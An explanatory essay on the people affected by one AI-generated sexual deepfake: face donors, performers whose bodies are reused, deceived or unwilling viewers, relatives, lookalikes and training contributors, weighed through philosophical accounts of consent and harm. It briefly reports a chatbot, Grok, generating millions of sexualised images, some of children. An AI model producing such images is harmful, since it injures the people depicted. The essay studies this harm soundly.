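# Counting every absent person harmed by a single AI-generated output

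## The people one generated output can affect

An output is an image, video, speech or text that a generative AI model produces in response to a user's request. Some outputs show real people or draw on recordings of them. Sexual images are the best-documented kind. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted videos in which the faces of famous actresses replaced those of pornographic performers, and *deepfake* has since become the general word for realistic images, video or audio fabricated or altered with AI. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) say in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, an expert opinion on criminal law reform, that over 90% of deepfakes are sexually explicit and target women. These deepfakes are one form of non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or nude images, real or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without the consent of a person shown in them.

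Suppose a man has ordinary photographs of a woman he works with. He asks a model to put her face on the body of an adult performer in a scene the performer recorded years ago, and the model does it. He posts the video on a public website. Many of the strangers who watch it believe it is real, and within a week somebody has sent it to the woman's sister.

### Everyone the video touches

The man is the user. He has something at stake himself: *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a research paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly (Bailie, 2026), reports that a growing number of countries punish people for making such material as well as for sharing it. But he is the only affected person who can speak to the model. The rest are absent third parties, meaning people who are affected by an output, are not the user, the developer or the AI company, and take no part in the conversation.

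The woman from his workplace is the face donor, the person whose face or recognisable likeness appears in a synthetic image. The term does not imply consent. Celebrities were the first targets, but *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of material on the anonymous forum 4chan, found that people who are not celebrities made up 55.78% of targets there, and 60.26% in video. Allison Mahoney, a lawyer who works with abuse survivors, told Jessica Klein of MIT Technology Review (2026) about clients who do not sleep at night and are losing their hair. McGlynn and Toparlak write that many victims experience the making of the image, even before it is published, as an assault and an implicit threat to share it. One victim came to see the original photographs, which she had treasured, as pictures of an assault.

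The performer is the body donor, the person whose recorded body appears under someone else's face. Klein describes the experience of one performer, under the pseudonym Jennifer. In 2023 Jennifer ran a new professional headshot through a facial recognition program to see whether it would find the pornography she had made in her early twenties. It found one of her old videos with another face on her body. At first she thought it showed a different person, but then she recognised the garish background of a scene she had shot around 2013. The program had matched her because her cheekbones, brow and chin shape were still visible after the swap. She described the feeling of being "part of somebody else's abuse". Some body donors never freely agreed to the original recording either. McGlynn and Toparlak point to a dataset for making sexual deepfakes that includes images from producers convicted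 of sex trafficking, so each new video spreads the earlier abuse further. There is less evidence about body donors than about face donors. It consists largely of testimony from performers and their lawyers, and Klein notes that researchers have studied the effects on body donors less often.

Public debate about deepfakes has mostly left out the performers whose bodies appear in them. The journalist Samantha Cole, who has reported on deepfakes since 2017, argues in 404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can’t Leave Sex Workers Behind* that even when the target is not famous, "the narrative centers on that person as the sole victim", although there are "at least two people in every deepfake". Official figures also leave performers out. In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 websites of sexual deepfakes. Cole (2026), in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*,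 reports his office's estimate that the people under investigation had turned about 1,200 people's photos into sexual images of them. Greig (2026), in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, writes that the sites let users exploit "the faces and bodies of real people", but also gives a single count of the people shown, which covers only those whose faces were used. Neither journalist reports the number of performers, which could range from none, if the makers used only invented bodies, to a great many.

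Viewers are people other than the user who later see or hear an output. Some want to see the video and believe it, while others, like the sister, never wanted to see it. Deception can also cost viewers money, as Klein found when she spoke to the performer Tanya Tate. A fan had sent $20,000 to a scammer who used an AI-generated Tate to seduce him, and several other men who had lost money to a fake Tate blamed the real one. How much weight deceived viewers deserve is debatable. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio‑technical continuation of gendered power*, cites a growing body of scholarship that sees the central harm as making and circulating the images without consent, rather than deceiving viewers. That view affects how the harms are ranked, but the man who lost $20,000 still belongs in the count.

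Relatives of the person depicted can suffer whether or not they see the output. The British broadcaster Narinder Kaur says that more than 20 pornographic deepfakes of her have circulated on X despite her repeated reports to police. Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Utterly Degraded'* (2026) describes effects on her family as well as on her.

The last group is the training contributors, people whose images helped to train the model but who do not appear in the output. There may be millions of them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) places training datasets at the start of the chain that leads to an abusive image, and reports that researchers have found pornography, non-consensual intimate images or known child sexual abuse material in general-purpose image collections such as LAION-5B. The group almost certainly includes many people, but an individual performer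 can rarely show that she is one of them. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told Klein that the models are "a black box", though he thinks it reasonable to assume that developers train on online pornography.

### How the list changes with the type of image

The list just given fits a face swap. Other techniques use other people's material, and the list changes with them.

The maker of a face swap combines existing recordings of two people. One person supplies the face, and the other supplies the body and its movements.

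A "nudify" edit starts from one photograph of a clothed person, and the model replaces the clothes with a naked body. The model normally generates this body from patterns it learned across a very large number of pictures, rather than pasting in a stored one. Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Deepfake Boom Is Outpacing Europe’s Safeguards* loosely describes these tools as "remixing existing photos of nude bodies" to fit the face and outline in the photograph. Because the body is invented, the result shows only the person in the photograph, and the people whose pictures the model learned from are training contributors.

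A person can make a fully generated image without supplying a source picture or video, but the image may still show someone recognisable. McGlynn and Toparlak give the example of the sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift, which required no original video. If a fully generated image shows nobody in particular, it has neither a face donor nor a body donor.

A face swap can also affect the person whose face is replaced. In 404 Media's *‘AI Instagram Influencers’ Are Deepfaking Their Faces Onto Real Women’s Bodies*, a reporter traced accounts whose owners put an invented face on videos taken from real models and sex workers, then sold subscriptions to the invented woman. One of these characters, "Sophie Skye", had 258,000 Instagram followers. The face stayed the same across videos, but the bodies came from different women. Anyone who checked such a video only for a stolen face would miss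 the woman whose body was used.

| Type of image | Face donor | Body donor | Training contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reverse swap (invented face, real recording) | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Nudify" edit | Yes, the person in the photograph | No | Yes |
| Fully generated, showing a recognisable person | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fully generated, showing nobody in particular | No | No | Yes |

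Viewers can enter every row once somebody shares the image. Relatives enter wherever there is someone to be related to.

Taken literally, Cole's remark about two people is true of the ordinary face swap but not of every deepfake. The ordinary face swap is also becoming less common. Corey Silverstein, a lawyer for the adult industry, told Klein that he now sees identifiable performers' bodies less often, because makers alter them or use generated ones. Ding and colleagues trace the same shift over eight years, from small face-swap programs to large general models such as Grok, the chatbot built into X. *From Celebrities to Anyone* cites an estimate that people used Grok to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, 23,000 of them of children. As the technique changes, videos draw less on a single performer who could in principle find herself in the result, and more on many contributors who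 cannot.

### Harming and wronging

These people may not all belong on one list, depending on whether it counts people who were harmed or people who were wronged. Harming someone means leaving them worse off, for instance frightened, poorer or less employable. Wronging someone means violating a claim they hold, such as a householder's claim that nobody enter uninvited. The two usually go together, but either can occur alone. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into a house without damaging the lock, naps in the owner's bed and leaves everything clean. The stranger has wronged the owner without leaving him worse off.

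Benn (2025) similarly argues in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* that makers of sexual deepfakes can wrong people "even when they are not necessarily harmed", because making pornography from a person's likeness or photograph requires that person's consent. If the man in the example never posts his video and nobody ever learns of it, the count of harms may be zero, but the count of wrongs is at least one, or two if Benn is right that a picture can still be "of" a woman whom nobody could recognise in it.

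A person can also be harmed without being wronged. Bowen (2025) observes in *In defense of no one* that someone who permissibly harms a culpable attacker in self-defence does not wrong the attacker. Likewise, if the woman reports the man and he loses his job, he is worse off but has no complaint against her.

The philosopher Nico Cornell argues in a 2025 book that one person can wrong another without violating a right. Sandy Steel reviewed the book for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. In one of Cornell's cases, a man lies to a customer he dislikes, saying that a bridge has reopened. A colleague overhears, later heads for the bridge during an asthma attack, and finds it closed. Cornell holds that the liar wronged the colleague but violated no right of hers, since he could not have foreseen that she would rely on his words. Steel is less sure, and suggests that everyone may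 have a right not to suffer serious distress as a result of a lie. The sister in the video example has a stronger complaint than the colleague under either view. The man in that example may not have thought about her, but anyone could have predicted that a publicly posted video would reach the family.

### What absence changes

The woman and the performer are not present to object when the man makes his request, so the model has only his account. He may write that the woman is his girlfriend and has agreed, but she cannot correct him, and the model cannot check his claim with anyone else. Benn adds that one person cannot consent to sexual images on another's behalf, even with the authority to make medical decisions for them. The man's statement is therefore at best evidence that the woman consented, and it is no evidence that the performer did.

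Absent people also cannot report what they do not know about. Jennifer found her video by chance. So did the first client who brought Silverstein such a complaint, some 20 years ago, when she searched online for Nicole Kidman and found Kidman's face on her own scene. Other performers hear from fans who recognise a tattoo or a scar. Even those who find out may not report it because, as Bragg said when he announced the seizures, targets of deepfakes might not know that anyone can do anything about them. Complaints will therefore tend to undercount everyone on the list, and body donors more than face donors, whose acquaintances can easily recognise them.

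Somebody therefore has to consider the absent people before the model answers. AI companies that do this use a refusal policy, the rules that decide when a model declines all or part of a request. A rule may be based on a harm assessment, a structured judgement of whom an output could hurt, how badly and how probably. Some companies also publish a model specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes passages from Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude that include the number of people affected among the factors to weigh.

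Anyone who writes such rules faces two questions: who belongs on the list, and what difference a longer list makes to a decision. A person might qualify by being harmed, by being wronged, or merely by having a photograph somewhere in the training data. In the example, a longer list may make no difference, because the face donor has not consented and that is reason enough to refuse, with or without counting the performer, the sister and a million training contributors. A longer list could matter if the woman herself asked for a video with her own face in it, because the one person whom public debate would have named would then have agreed, while the performer still had not.

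## Why both the face donor and the body donor have a claim

The woman in the example never took part in the sex shown in the video, which comes from a scene the performer agreed to and took part in years ago. If the man keeps the file to himself, it is not obvious what either of them can object to, since nobody touched the woman and the performer's scene was already public. Benn tries to explain why people whose images go into such a video can object, without relying on evidence that it harms them. Her argument closely fits the face donor, but it fits the body donor only with a further step that Benn does not take.

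### How an image can be "of" someone

One long-standing objection to pornography concerns what people suffer while being filmed, so it doesn't cover a woman who was absent from the filming. Benn replies that an act and a picture of the act need separate permission. For example, a witness may give evidence in a British court, but photographing the witness there is illegal. Conversely, nobody may commit a war crime, but a journalist may photograph one. If a couple have sex in a rented flat where the owner has hidden a camera, the sex is not wrong, but the owner wrongs them by recording it without their consent.

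Benn finds that neither defamation nor privacy explains what is wrong in every case. Defamation requires damage to a reputation, so it cannot explain why a woman might object to a deepfake of sex that carries no stigma where she lives. A violation of privacy requires an intrusion, and the man who made the deepfake may have used an ordinary photograph that the woman posted herself. His video looks like an intrusion into her sex life but contains no information about it. Benn concludes that the deepfake is wrong because the person whose image it uses did not consent.

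Benn describes two connections that make an image an image of a particular person. One is resemblance, which holds when somebody could recognise the person in the picture. The other is material connection, the causal link between a person and a photograph taken of them. A photograph of someone from the neck down, out of focus or in silhouette is still a picture of that person, even if she could not recognise herself in it. Benn cites Susan Sontag's remark that most people would rather have a faded, barely legible photograph of Shakespeare than another glorious portrait by Holbein. They would value the photograph for its material connection to him, however little it showed.

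Resemblance may not even be enough without some causal history behind it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, so it has not drawn him. Benn infers that being recognisable in a deepfake matters because the deepfake is made from real photographs.

Editing a photograph does not automatically destroy either connection. From the 1850s, photographers combined several negatives into one print, partly because the sky and the sitter needed different exposures, and Victorian portrait studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists. Phone apps now apply filters before the user takes the picture, so no unaltered original exists. Putting a filter on a sexual photograph does not remove the need for consent, and Benn finds no sharp line between such a filter and a deepfake.

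In her last step, she explains how a harmless snapshot can come to need sexual consent. She borrows a definition from the philosopher Michael Rea: something is pornography if it is reasonable to believe that most of its intended audience will use it as pornography. On that definition, the same nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe could be pornography in *Hustler* but not in *Life*. Adding sexual material can also turn a picture into pornography. The man does this when he puts the woman's face on the performer's body, and he then needs the woman's consent.

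### Extending the argument to the performer

The face donor has both connections to the video, since it was made from photographs of her and looks like her. She has a claim even if the man never shares the video and she never hears of it.

The claim of someone recognisable in a fully generated image is slightly less settled. Benn says her account can explain why such an image is objectionable when the maker intends people to recognise the subject, but in a note she leaves open whether that intention is enough if no photograph of the subject was involved. This question probably matters little in practice, because a model that can produce a convincing picture of a famous singer has almost certainly learned her face from photographs.

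The body donor has mainly the material connection. Most of what the viewer sees from the neck down is a recording of her, even though few strangers could tell whose body it is. Benn does not discuss performers as a separate group, so applying her argument to them is an inference. The step about Monroe does not support the performer's claim, because her scene was pornography from the start and she agreed to make it. A sceptic could say that her consent still stands and that a face swap wrongs her no more than a pirated copy does.

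Benn's treatment of revenge pornography suggests an answer. If a woman agrees to sex and to being filmed, her partner still wrongs her if he posts the film without asking, because distribution needs separate consent. Turning the recording into a different piece of pornography seems to need separate consent too. The performer agreed to appear as herself in a particular scene, but the man's video uses her body to show a sexual act by a woman who agreed to nothing. A performer who was happy with the original scene could have good reason to refuse to take part in that. Jennifer's complaint that she had become part of someone else's abuse is of this kind, and it would not apply to a pirated copy of the original scene.

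Material connection is of practical use because software can come close to detecting it. Jessica Klein reports in MIT Technology Review that the copyright enforcement company Takedown Piracy records tens of thousands of small visual data points from each of its clients' videos and searches the internet for matches. The software still finds a match when someone has altered the video or replaced the performer's face, often before the performer knows the copy exists. It can do this without anyone recognising her, as long as part of the original recording remains in the copy.

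### Where the connection runs out

Benn's reviewers gave her two cases that seem to show that material connection includes too many people. In the first, a photographer is as much a cause of a photograph as the person in front of the lens, but nobody would call it a picture of the photographer. In the second, one of two people having sex in an alley leaves a handprint in the wet paint of a fence, and the fence's owner later uses the handprint in a pornographic image. Does the owner need that person's consent?

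Benn does not think there is an answer that everyone would accept. She proposes a sliding scale on which a person with a material connection to an image has a stronger claim the more it resembles them, but keeps some claim even when nobody could identify them. She adds that it would be natural to object to some uses of a mere trace, such as a racist terrorist organisation adopting one's handprint as its symbol. She sets aside people who helped to cause a photograph but do not appear in it.

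That restriction makes claims easier to count. It includes the performer, whose body the camera captured, but not the camera operator who filmed her scene. But Benn has only postponed the question of whether the operator has a claim, so the list could still grow.

The sliding scale causes more trouble. The adult-industry lawyer Corey Silverstein told Klein that makers sometimes erase a birthmark or change the size of a body part. When he asks performers how they know a body is theirs, they tend to reply, "It just does." On Benn's scale each of these edits weakens the performer's claim, which seems wrong. A man who edits out a tattoo has used the performer's recording just as much, and has made it harder for her to complain. It would be better to say that the material connection determines whether he has wronged her, while resemblance affects how much harm she is likely to suffer. If people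 recognise her body, she may be harassed or lose work. The edits also matter in court, where a claim often depends on whether anyone can identify her.

Even a material connection can be too weak to matter. Benn imagines someone using a single pixel from a photograph of one person to set the skin colour in a sexual image of another. She thinks this link is perhaps too weak to require the first person's consent, and she leaves the exact threshold to later work.

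Whether training contributors have a claim depends on where that line is drawn. In a note on generative models, Benn writes that if the chain never breaks, her argument could support an objection from anyone whose images helped train a model whenever that model makes any pornography. Each sexual output would then have perhaps millions of claimants, and they would be the same claimants whether the output showed the woman at the office or an invented couple who look like nobody. A claim that applies equally to every sexual output cannot help anyone decide which ones to refuse.

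There is good reason to think the chain usually does break. In the pixel case, somebody can at least point to the pixel. After training on an enormous collection, nobody can normally point to the part of an output that came from one contributor, and leaving her out would probably have changed nothing visible. But if a developer builds a model from the recordings of only one or a few performers, each will have contributed a great deal, and the output might well resemble her.

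Training contributors could still have a strong complaint about the training itself. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, told Klein that it can be "kind of … nonconsensual" to use people's material in ways that differ from what they reasonably expected when they made it. That complaint is against the developer who collected the recordings. The wrong is complete before any user types a request, so refusing one video does not undo it.

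When a maker uses a wholly generated body instead of a recorded one, the woman whose face appears has the same claim as before, but many contributors with faint claims replace the one performer who had a clear claim. Contributors with faint claims can still suffer serious losses. Klein describes performers' fear that models trained on their work will produce material that replaces it. A performer could lose her living this way even if no output contains a detectable trace of her.

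### Consent given to a website or a producer

Nearly everyone who posts a photograph online has accepted terms of service that give the website broad rights over it, which might count as consent. Benn replies that clicking "accept" rarely amounts to real consent, because people do not understand what they are agreeing to and often cannot refuse a service they depend on. She also thinks that sexual consent follows stricter rules than other kinds. Just as nobody can give it on another person's behalf, arguably nobody can give it in advance for every future use.

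Performers face a stronger version of the objection because they signed contracts specifically about sexual material. Silverstein told MIT Technology Review that contracts from before the AI boom might let a publisher do anything with the content using technology that existed at the time or was discovered later. When performers signed them, the likely change was from videotape to DVD, which changed how customers watched a scene but not the scene itself. Jennifer describes the risks from AI as "retroactively placed".

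Benn's point about careless clicking applies less well to these contracts, because a performer who negotiated a fee and signed a document may well have understood most of it. The point about blank cheques applies better, since she could not have had in mind a use that nobody had yet invented. In the ordinary face swap, though, the contract hardly matters. It gave rights to a producer, and the man who took the scene from the internet has no agreement with anybody. Old contracts matter when a publisher uses its own archive to train a model, or sells the archive to someone who will.

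Some performers now sign with companies that run AI duplicates of them for paying fans, partly so that a contract will state who owns the likeness. Kiki Daire said in September 2025 that her contract with one such company, Spicey AI, gave her "a leg to stand on" against unauthorised copies. The company shut down several months later. Rachael Cavalli, who signed with a similar site, told Klein that she has no time to search for companies misusing her image. Performers can explicitly consent to one use of their likeness, but this does little to stop other uses.

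### Other explanations of the wrong

Other philosophers explain the wrong differently, and their accounts differ in whom they include. They agree that a man does something wrong when he spreads a sexual deepfake of a woman without her consent, but they say much less about the performer whose body appears in it.

In 2020, Carl Öhman described what he called the pervert's dilemma. He imagined a man who makes a sexual deepfake from pictures a woman has posted, using technology which guarantees that neither she nor anyone else will ever find out. Most people think this is wrong but that a private sexual fantasy about her would be permissible, and it is hard to say what the difference is. Öhman's solution is to look beyond the two individuals. He argues that deepfake pornography, even a file kept private, is part of a social system that degrades women.

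In *Deepfakes at face value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) accepts much of this but objects that it does not isolate what is wrong with the deepfake itself. If the secret video showed a rich, white, heterosexual man, most people would still think its maker had wronged him, and the oppression of women cannot explain why. Benn similarly objects that arguments about women as a group do not explain the grievance of the particular person in the picture. Öhman's account does help in counting the people harmed, because it gives no priority to the woman whose face appears. The performer is usually a woman too, and the same system degrades her. But the account does not explain what complaint either of them has as an individual.

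*“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* distinguishes computer simulation from fantasy because a simulation turns another person's identity into an object outside the user's mind. That somebody could keep or copy this object only makes the matter more serious. Kirkpatrick similarly distinguishes a thought from a lasting artefact, but he concedes that some people will see a private deepfake as a fantasy with better technology, and that intuitions conflict here.

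De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes are wrong chiefly when they portray people in ways they would be unwilling to appear, though it also matters whether the video deceives viewers and what its maker intended. The right she defends covers a person's face and voice, because these are closely tied to identity. This account fits the woman at the office exactly, but it fits the performer badly because viewers who know nothing about her do not take the video as a portrayal of her.

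In a footnote, de Ruiter sets aside deepfakes that disguise the person on film. Her example is the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya*, which put volunteers' faces over those of LGBT people persecuted in Russia so that they could speak without being recognised. These witnesses are body donors, because their recorded bodies appear under other faces, but the replacement protected them. Putting a new face on someone's recorded body is therefore not wrong in itself, and the most natural way to distinguish the witnesses from Jennifer is by consent.

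Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, come closer to counting both women. They borrow the word "frankenporn" from Samantha Cole for videos that join one woman's face to another's body, and they point out that the performers did not consent either. The figure on the screen is made of parts of two people and has no will, so the maker can have it do whatever he likes, which Rini and Cohen call virtual domination. They quote a retired performer, Alia James, who told Cole that such videos show "a complete lack of respect" for the performers in them as well as for the actresses.

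Even so, Rini and Cohen's account treats the two women differently. They describe virtual domination as aimed at specific women, and the customers on the deepfake forums wanted particular actresses or their own former girlfriends. The customer seldom has the performer in mind, and another woman's body would have done just as well. That may be more dehumanising in one way, but it makes her an odd target for domination. On their account, she can object to being treated as interchangeable, and she also has Benn's simpler objection that nobody asked her.

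Kirkpatrick himself thinks people have an interest in deciding who may do what with their image, whether or not the result is bad for them. His clearest illustration is a forged cheque. A owes B £50. Before A can pay, B steals A's chequebook, forges A's signature on a cheque for £50 and cashes it. B has received only what he was owed, but he has still wronged A, because the payment was A's to authorise.

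Kirkpatrick applies this to a pornographic actor. Someone hires a body double to re-enact one of the actor's real scenes frame by frame, then puts the actor's face on the double. The result is accurate and reveals only what was already public. It is hard to explain what is wrong with it using an account based on false portrayal, but Kirkpatrick can say that the maker has forged a performance.

The porn performer in the example is the face donor, and Kirkpatrick does not ask what the body double might object to. His central idea is a right not to have one's face, voice or other bodily features used as raw material for generating new performances. This fits the ordinary body donor imperfectly, because the face swap reuses a performance she really gave. A broader part of his view fits her better: consent to show an intimate image in one setting does not extend to others, and making an image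 public does not permit every use of it. On that basis, the body donor can object to the man's video even though anyone could already watch the original.

Benn's account includes the body donor most easily, because a material connection does not depend on who the audience thinks it is watching. Someone who finds that connection too weak to support a moral claim could still include the performer under Kirkpatrick's view. De Ruiter's emphasis on face and voice is the main reason to doubt that the performer's claim is as strong as the face donor's. That doubt seems fair, because the video misleads people about the woman at the office, and she will usually have more to fear from it.

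### What performers report

We can't tell from these arguments how badly a face swap affects the person whose body is used. Most of the available evidence on that comes from Klein's May 2026 article in MIT Technology Review. Jennifer told Klein that finding the video felt like "wearing somebody else's face like a mask", and compared the practice to a new form of sexual violence. She had already written on social media that it was traumatic for the person whose body appears, and that she had never seen anyone ask whether it might be. She says she probably would not have made pornography if she had known how technology would be used on it. She now does sex work in person, which she considers easier to manage, though not necessarily safer.

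Jennifer says she was "a very minor performer" and concludes that the same thing could happen to anyone who has filmed a scene. Silverstein, who has practised since 2006, says many clients have come to him after finding their bodies under other people's faces. He remembers that the first was devastated.

Researchers call this kind of damage "embodied harms." ISD's *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026), a short notice from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and online threats, explains the term as real physiological and psychological damage from material that exists only virtually. Its examples are self-censorship and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Klein applies the term to both face donors and body donors, but the detailed reports behind it are mostly about faces. Anne Craanen,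 a researcher at the institute, describes people who find their faces in sexual deepfakes as feeling silenced and withdrawing from public life. The lawyer Allison Mahoney was also speaking of face donors when she described depression and suicidal thoughts. It is reasonable to expect some of the same effects in performers, but Jennifer's testimony is better evidence for that than the general term is.

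Performers also report losing money, or fearing that they will. Allie Eve Knox told Klein that independent creators pay for equipment and locations and spend hours on editing and marketing, and that a copier gets all of this for free. Octavia Red does not perform certain acts, and worries that viewers will watch fake videos of her doing them instead of subscribing to her sites. She is sure such videos exist but did not say she had found one.

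The most direct loss comes from reverse swaps. Fortune (2024) reported that an account in the name of Julia Rossi was taking content from Carolina Samani, a creator in Miami, replacing her face and using the result to sell pornography. Samani complained to Instagram several times, but the account stayed up for many months and disappeared only while Fortune was investigating. The magazine also quotes a claim that many creators are "losing millions" in this way. Samani's case illustrates how a copier could divert a creator's customers, but it doesn't support a figure that large.

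This testimony establishes that some performers suffer distress and that some copiers profit from their work, but not how common either is. Performers who find a swapped video and aren't bothered by it have little reason to call a lawyer or talk to a journalist. A survey of performers would help, though it would reach only those who know such a video of them exists. Takedown Piracy's matching software could find some of the others. The company has fingerprinted more than half a billion videos and had 130 million copyrighted videos removed from Google alone, but has not tracked how many of those showed a client's body under someone else's face.

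## Viewers, lookalikes and groups who are harmed without being depicted

The woman and the performer can each point to something in the man's video that came from her. The video can also harm people who supplied no part of it. It may deceive viewers, reach people who never wanted to see it, or hurt the woman's relatives or a stranger who looks like the person on screen. Large numbers of such videos may also change how men treat women who appear in none of them. The evidence for these harms is uneven. Deceived viewers can often state their losses in dollars, but effects on women as a group are much harder to measure.

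### Deceived viewers

The fan who sent $20,000 to a scammer using an AI-generated Tanya Tate later chatted with the real Tate on Mynx, a sexting app. He asked whether she knew him, and his eyes began to water when she said no. Tate told MIT Technology Review that some of the other men who were scammed using her likeness posted false statements about her online. When she reported one particularly aggressive man to the police, they told her he was exercising his "freedom of speech". Reba Rocket of Takedown Piracy says that other creators also get nasty emails from fans who have lost money to an impostor.

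The harm to Tate came through the harm to her audience. The men lost money because they believed the fake, and some then harassed the real Tate. A more convincing fake is therefore likely to be worse for both the men and Tate. A harm assessment limited to the people whose likeness the scammer used would include Tate, but it would not explain why strangers were harassing her.

Impersonation of adult creators seems common, though it is unclear how much of it involves AI. IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Claims She's the 'Most Catfished Woman on the Internet'* (2026) reports that CeCe Rose's team found 371 fake accounts in one day, and that impersonators allegedly used her identity to get money from fans. This self-reported figure counts accounts rather than victims.

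Hunter Bigham is a furniture sales executive in Mississippi who also promotes his own adult work online. According to AP's *Scammers Stole His Image To Lure the Lovesick* (2026), romance scammers have used his photographs for more than eight years. AP found 177 Facebook accounts using his picture under a single false name, Henry Clerk or Clark. At the peak, up to 15 victims a day contacted him, and the losses victims described to him total about $1.4 million. Some were sure he was the scammer. One said he knew where Bigham lived and vowed to destroy his son's career.

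The scammers did all this with stolen photographs, so large-scale romance fraud does not depend on generative AI. Benn makes a similar point about grooming, which is wrong whether the abuser uses a deepfake, an ordinary photograph or sweets. Strictly, a harm assessment should count only the extra loss that an output makes possible. There probably is some extra loss, because a victim cannot have a conversation with a still photograph, but it is hard to measure because nobody can say, for example, how much Tate's fan would have sent to a scammer who had only her publicity pictures.

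Deception of this kind doesn't need sexual content. eWeek's *AI Deepfake Scam Featuring Soap Opera Star Drained Woman of $431,000* (2025) describes Abigail Ruvalcaba, who believed she was in a relationship with Steve Burton, an actor in *General Hospital*. A scammer using AI persuaded her to send more than $81,000 in cash, gift cards and bitcoin, and she sold her flat for $350,000. Her daughter discovered the fraud after almost everything was gone.

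### Whether people detect or believe fakes

These frauds work because people often cannot recognise a fake. MIT Technology Review cites a 2025 study by Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics specialist, in which participants correctly identified AI-generated voices about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

A person can also have doubts about a video and still accept what it says. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, filmed an actor giving a lesson on viruses that lasted about seven and a half minutes, then made versions with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Each of 365 American adults watched either the original or one of the fakes and rated how accurate, authentic and believable it was on a seven-point scale. The flaws in the fakes lowered these ratings but had little effect on how much people learned. This did viewers no harm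 because the lesson was true, but they might accept a false message in the same way.

Wegmann and colleagues also showed 333 adults part of the real lesson, either as filmed or with a ghostly double laid over the picture. The double made the lesson less credible, although the speaker was real. An experiment with 355 adults and a fainter double confirmed the effect. Viewers seem to distrust a picture that looks wrong, whatever the cause. This makes clumsy fakes less credible, but it does the same to bad recordings of real events, and it may not affect polished fakes. The team collected its data in 2023, using a fake face only 256 pixels square. Current models leave far fewer visible flaws, so the results give little reason to expect viewers to protect themselves.

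Outside the laboratory, people may not look for technical flaws. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines reactions to a voice recording that Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, posted in March 2024. Gould presented it as a conversation between General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, and a deputy, and accused the general of orchestrating an attack on civilians. Investigators at Beam Mersad found that the recording was AI-generated, but only 10.3% of the comments on the post mentioned the use of AI. Most people who distrusted the post did so because it conflicted with their politics, and some who believed the recording interpreted it to suit their own side.

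Commenters are not a representative sample of listeners, and some listeners may suspect a fake without saying so. Even so, the Sudanese case gives a reason not to count everyone who rejects a fake as having detected it. Someone who rejects one fake recording for political reasons could easily believe the next one if it flatters the side they support.

### Unwilling and willing viewers

Somebody sent the video to the sister in the example, who did not choose to watch it. She may realise at once that it is fake and still be unable to forget it. Researchers seem to have paid much less attention to people in her position than to face donors, so the case for counting her rests mostly on argument.

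The philosopher Joel Feinberg discusses unwilling exposure in *Offense to Others* (1985). He asks the reader to imagine a bus ride on which other passengers do a series of disgusting or embarrassing things, and getting off would be seriously inconvenient. Feinberg thinks the passenger's disgust is usually not a harm, because it passes and leaves the person's interests unchanged. He still allows the law to restrict some offensive conduct, depending on how intense and lasting the offence is and how easily people can avoid it, but he thinks people who seek out the experience have no complaint.

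On this view, someone who merely dislikes knowing that sexual deepfakes exist has a very weak claim to be on the list. The sister's claim is much stronger because she could not avoid a video that arrived without warning, and her reaction may go well beyond offence if she loses sleep or becomes frightened for the woman.

Most of the strangers who look for the video are not its victims. In a University of Pennsylvania article, the researcher Sophie Maddocks says that making fake erotic images is "not inherently bad" and that the harm comes from making and distributing them without consent. If two adults agreed to appear in a synthetic scene and a third enjoyed watching it, it would be strange to call the third person injured. Older obscenity law came close to doing so because, as Benn explains, it relied on the idea that pornography depraves or corrupts whoever views it. Applying that idea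 to an adult who chose to watch and reports no ill effects would require good evidence of damage that he cannot see in himself.

A viewer who chooses to watch has not agreed to be deceived. Tate's fan wanted to spend time with Tate and agreed to pay because he wrongly believed he was doing so. But a man who enjoys the video of the woman at the office and wrongly thinks it is real has lost nothing obvious. His mistake matters mainly because of what he may do to her, such as telling her employer.

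Some people would hold willing viewers responsible too. *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a protest in Seoul in September 2024 at which 6,000 women demanded punishment for those who create, distribute or view synthetic sexual content made without consent. South Korea banned buying or consuming such content that same year, so a viewer who knows what he is watching can be an offender there.

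### Relatives and lookalikes

In July and August 2000 the *Sunday Mirror*, a British newspaper, ran a pornographic advertisement for an adult internet service in five consecutive issues. It showed a glamour model holding a telephone and inviting readers to see her online. The model, whom the court called Miss E, had agreed to the use of her picture. She happened to look very much like Kerry O'Shea, a 24-year-old who had nothing to do with the advertisement. The law firm Osborne Clarke writes that O'Shea's family and a family friend thought she had started a career in pornography. One aunt told the court that she "just could not believe it" when she saw the picture, and that she still thought it showed O'Shea.

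O'Shea sued for libel. In the High Court judgment, *O'Shea v. MGN Ltd and others*, Morland (2001) called it the first English case of its kind. Lawyers could find only two similar claims anywhere, from New York in 1901 and East Africa in 1968. Both had failed, and both plaintiffs had wrongly insisted that they were the person photographed, whereas O'Shea accepted that the photograph in this case was of Miss E.

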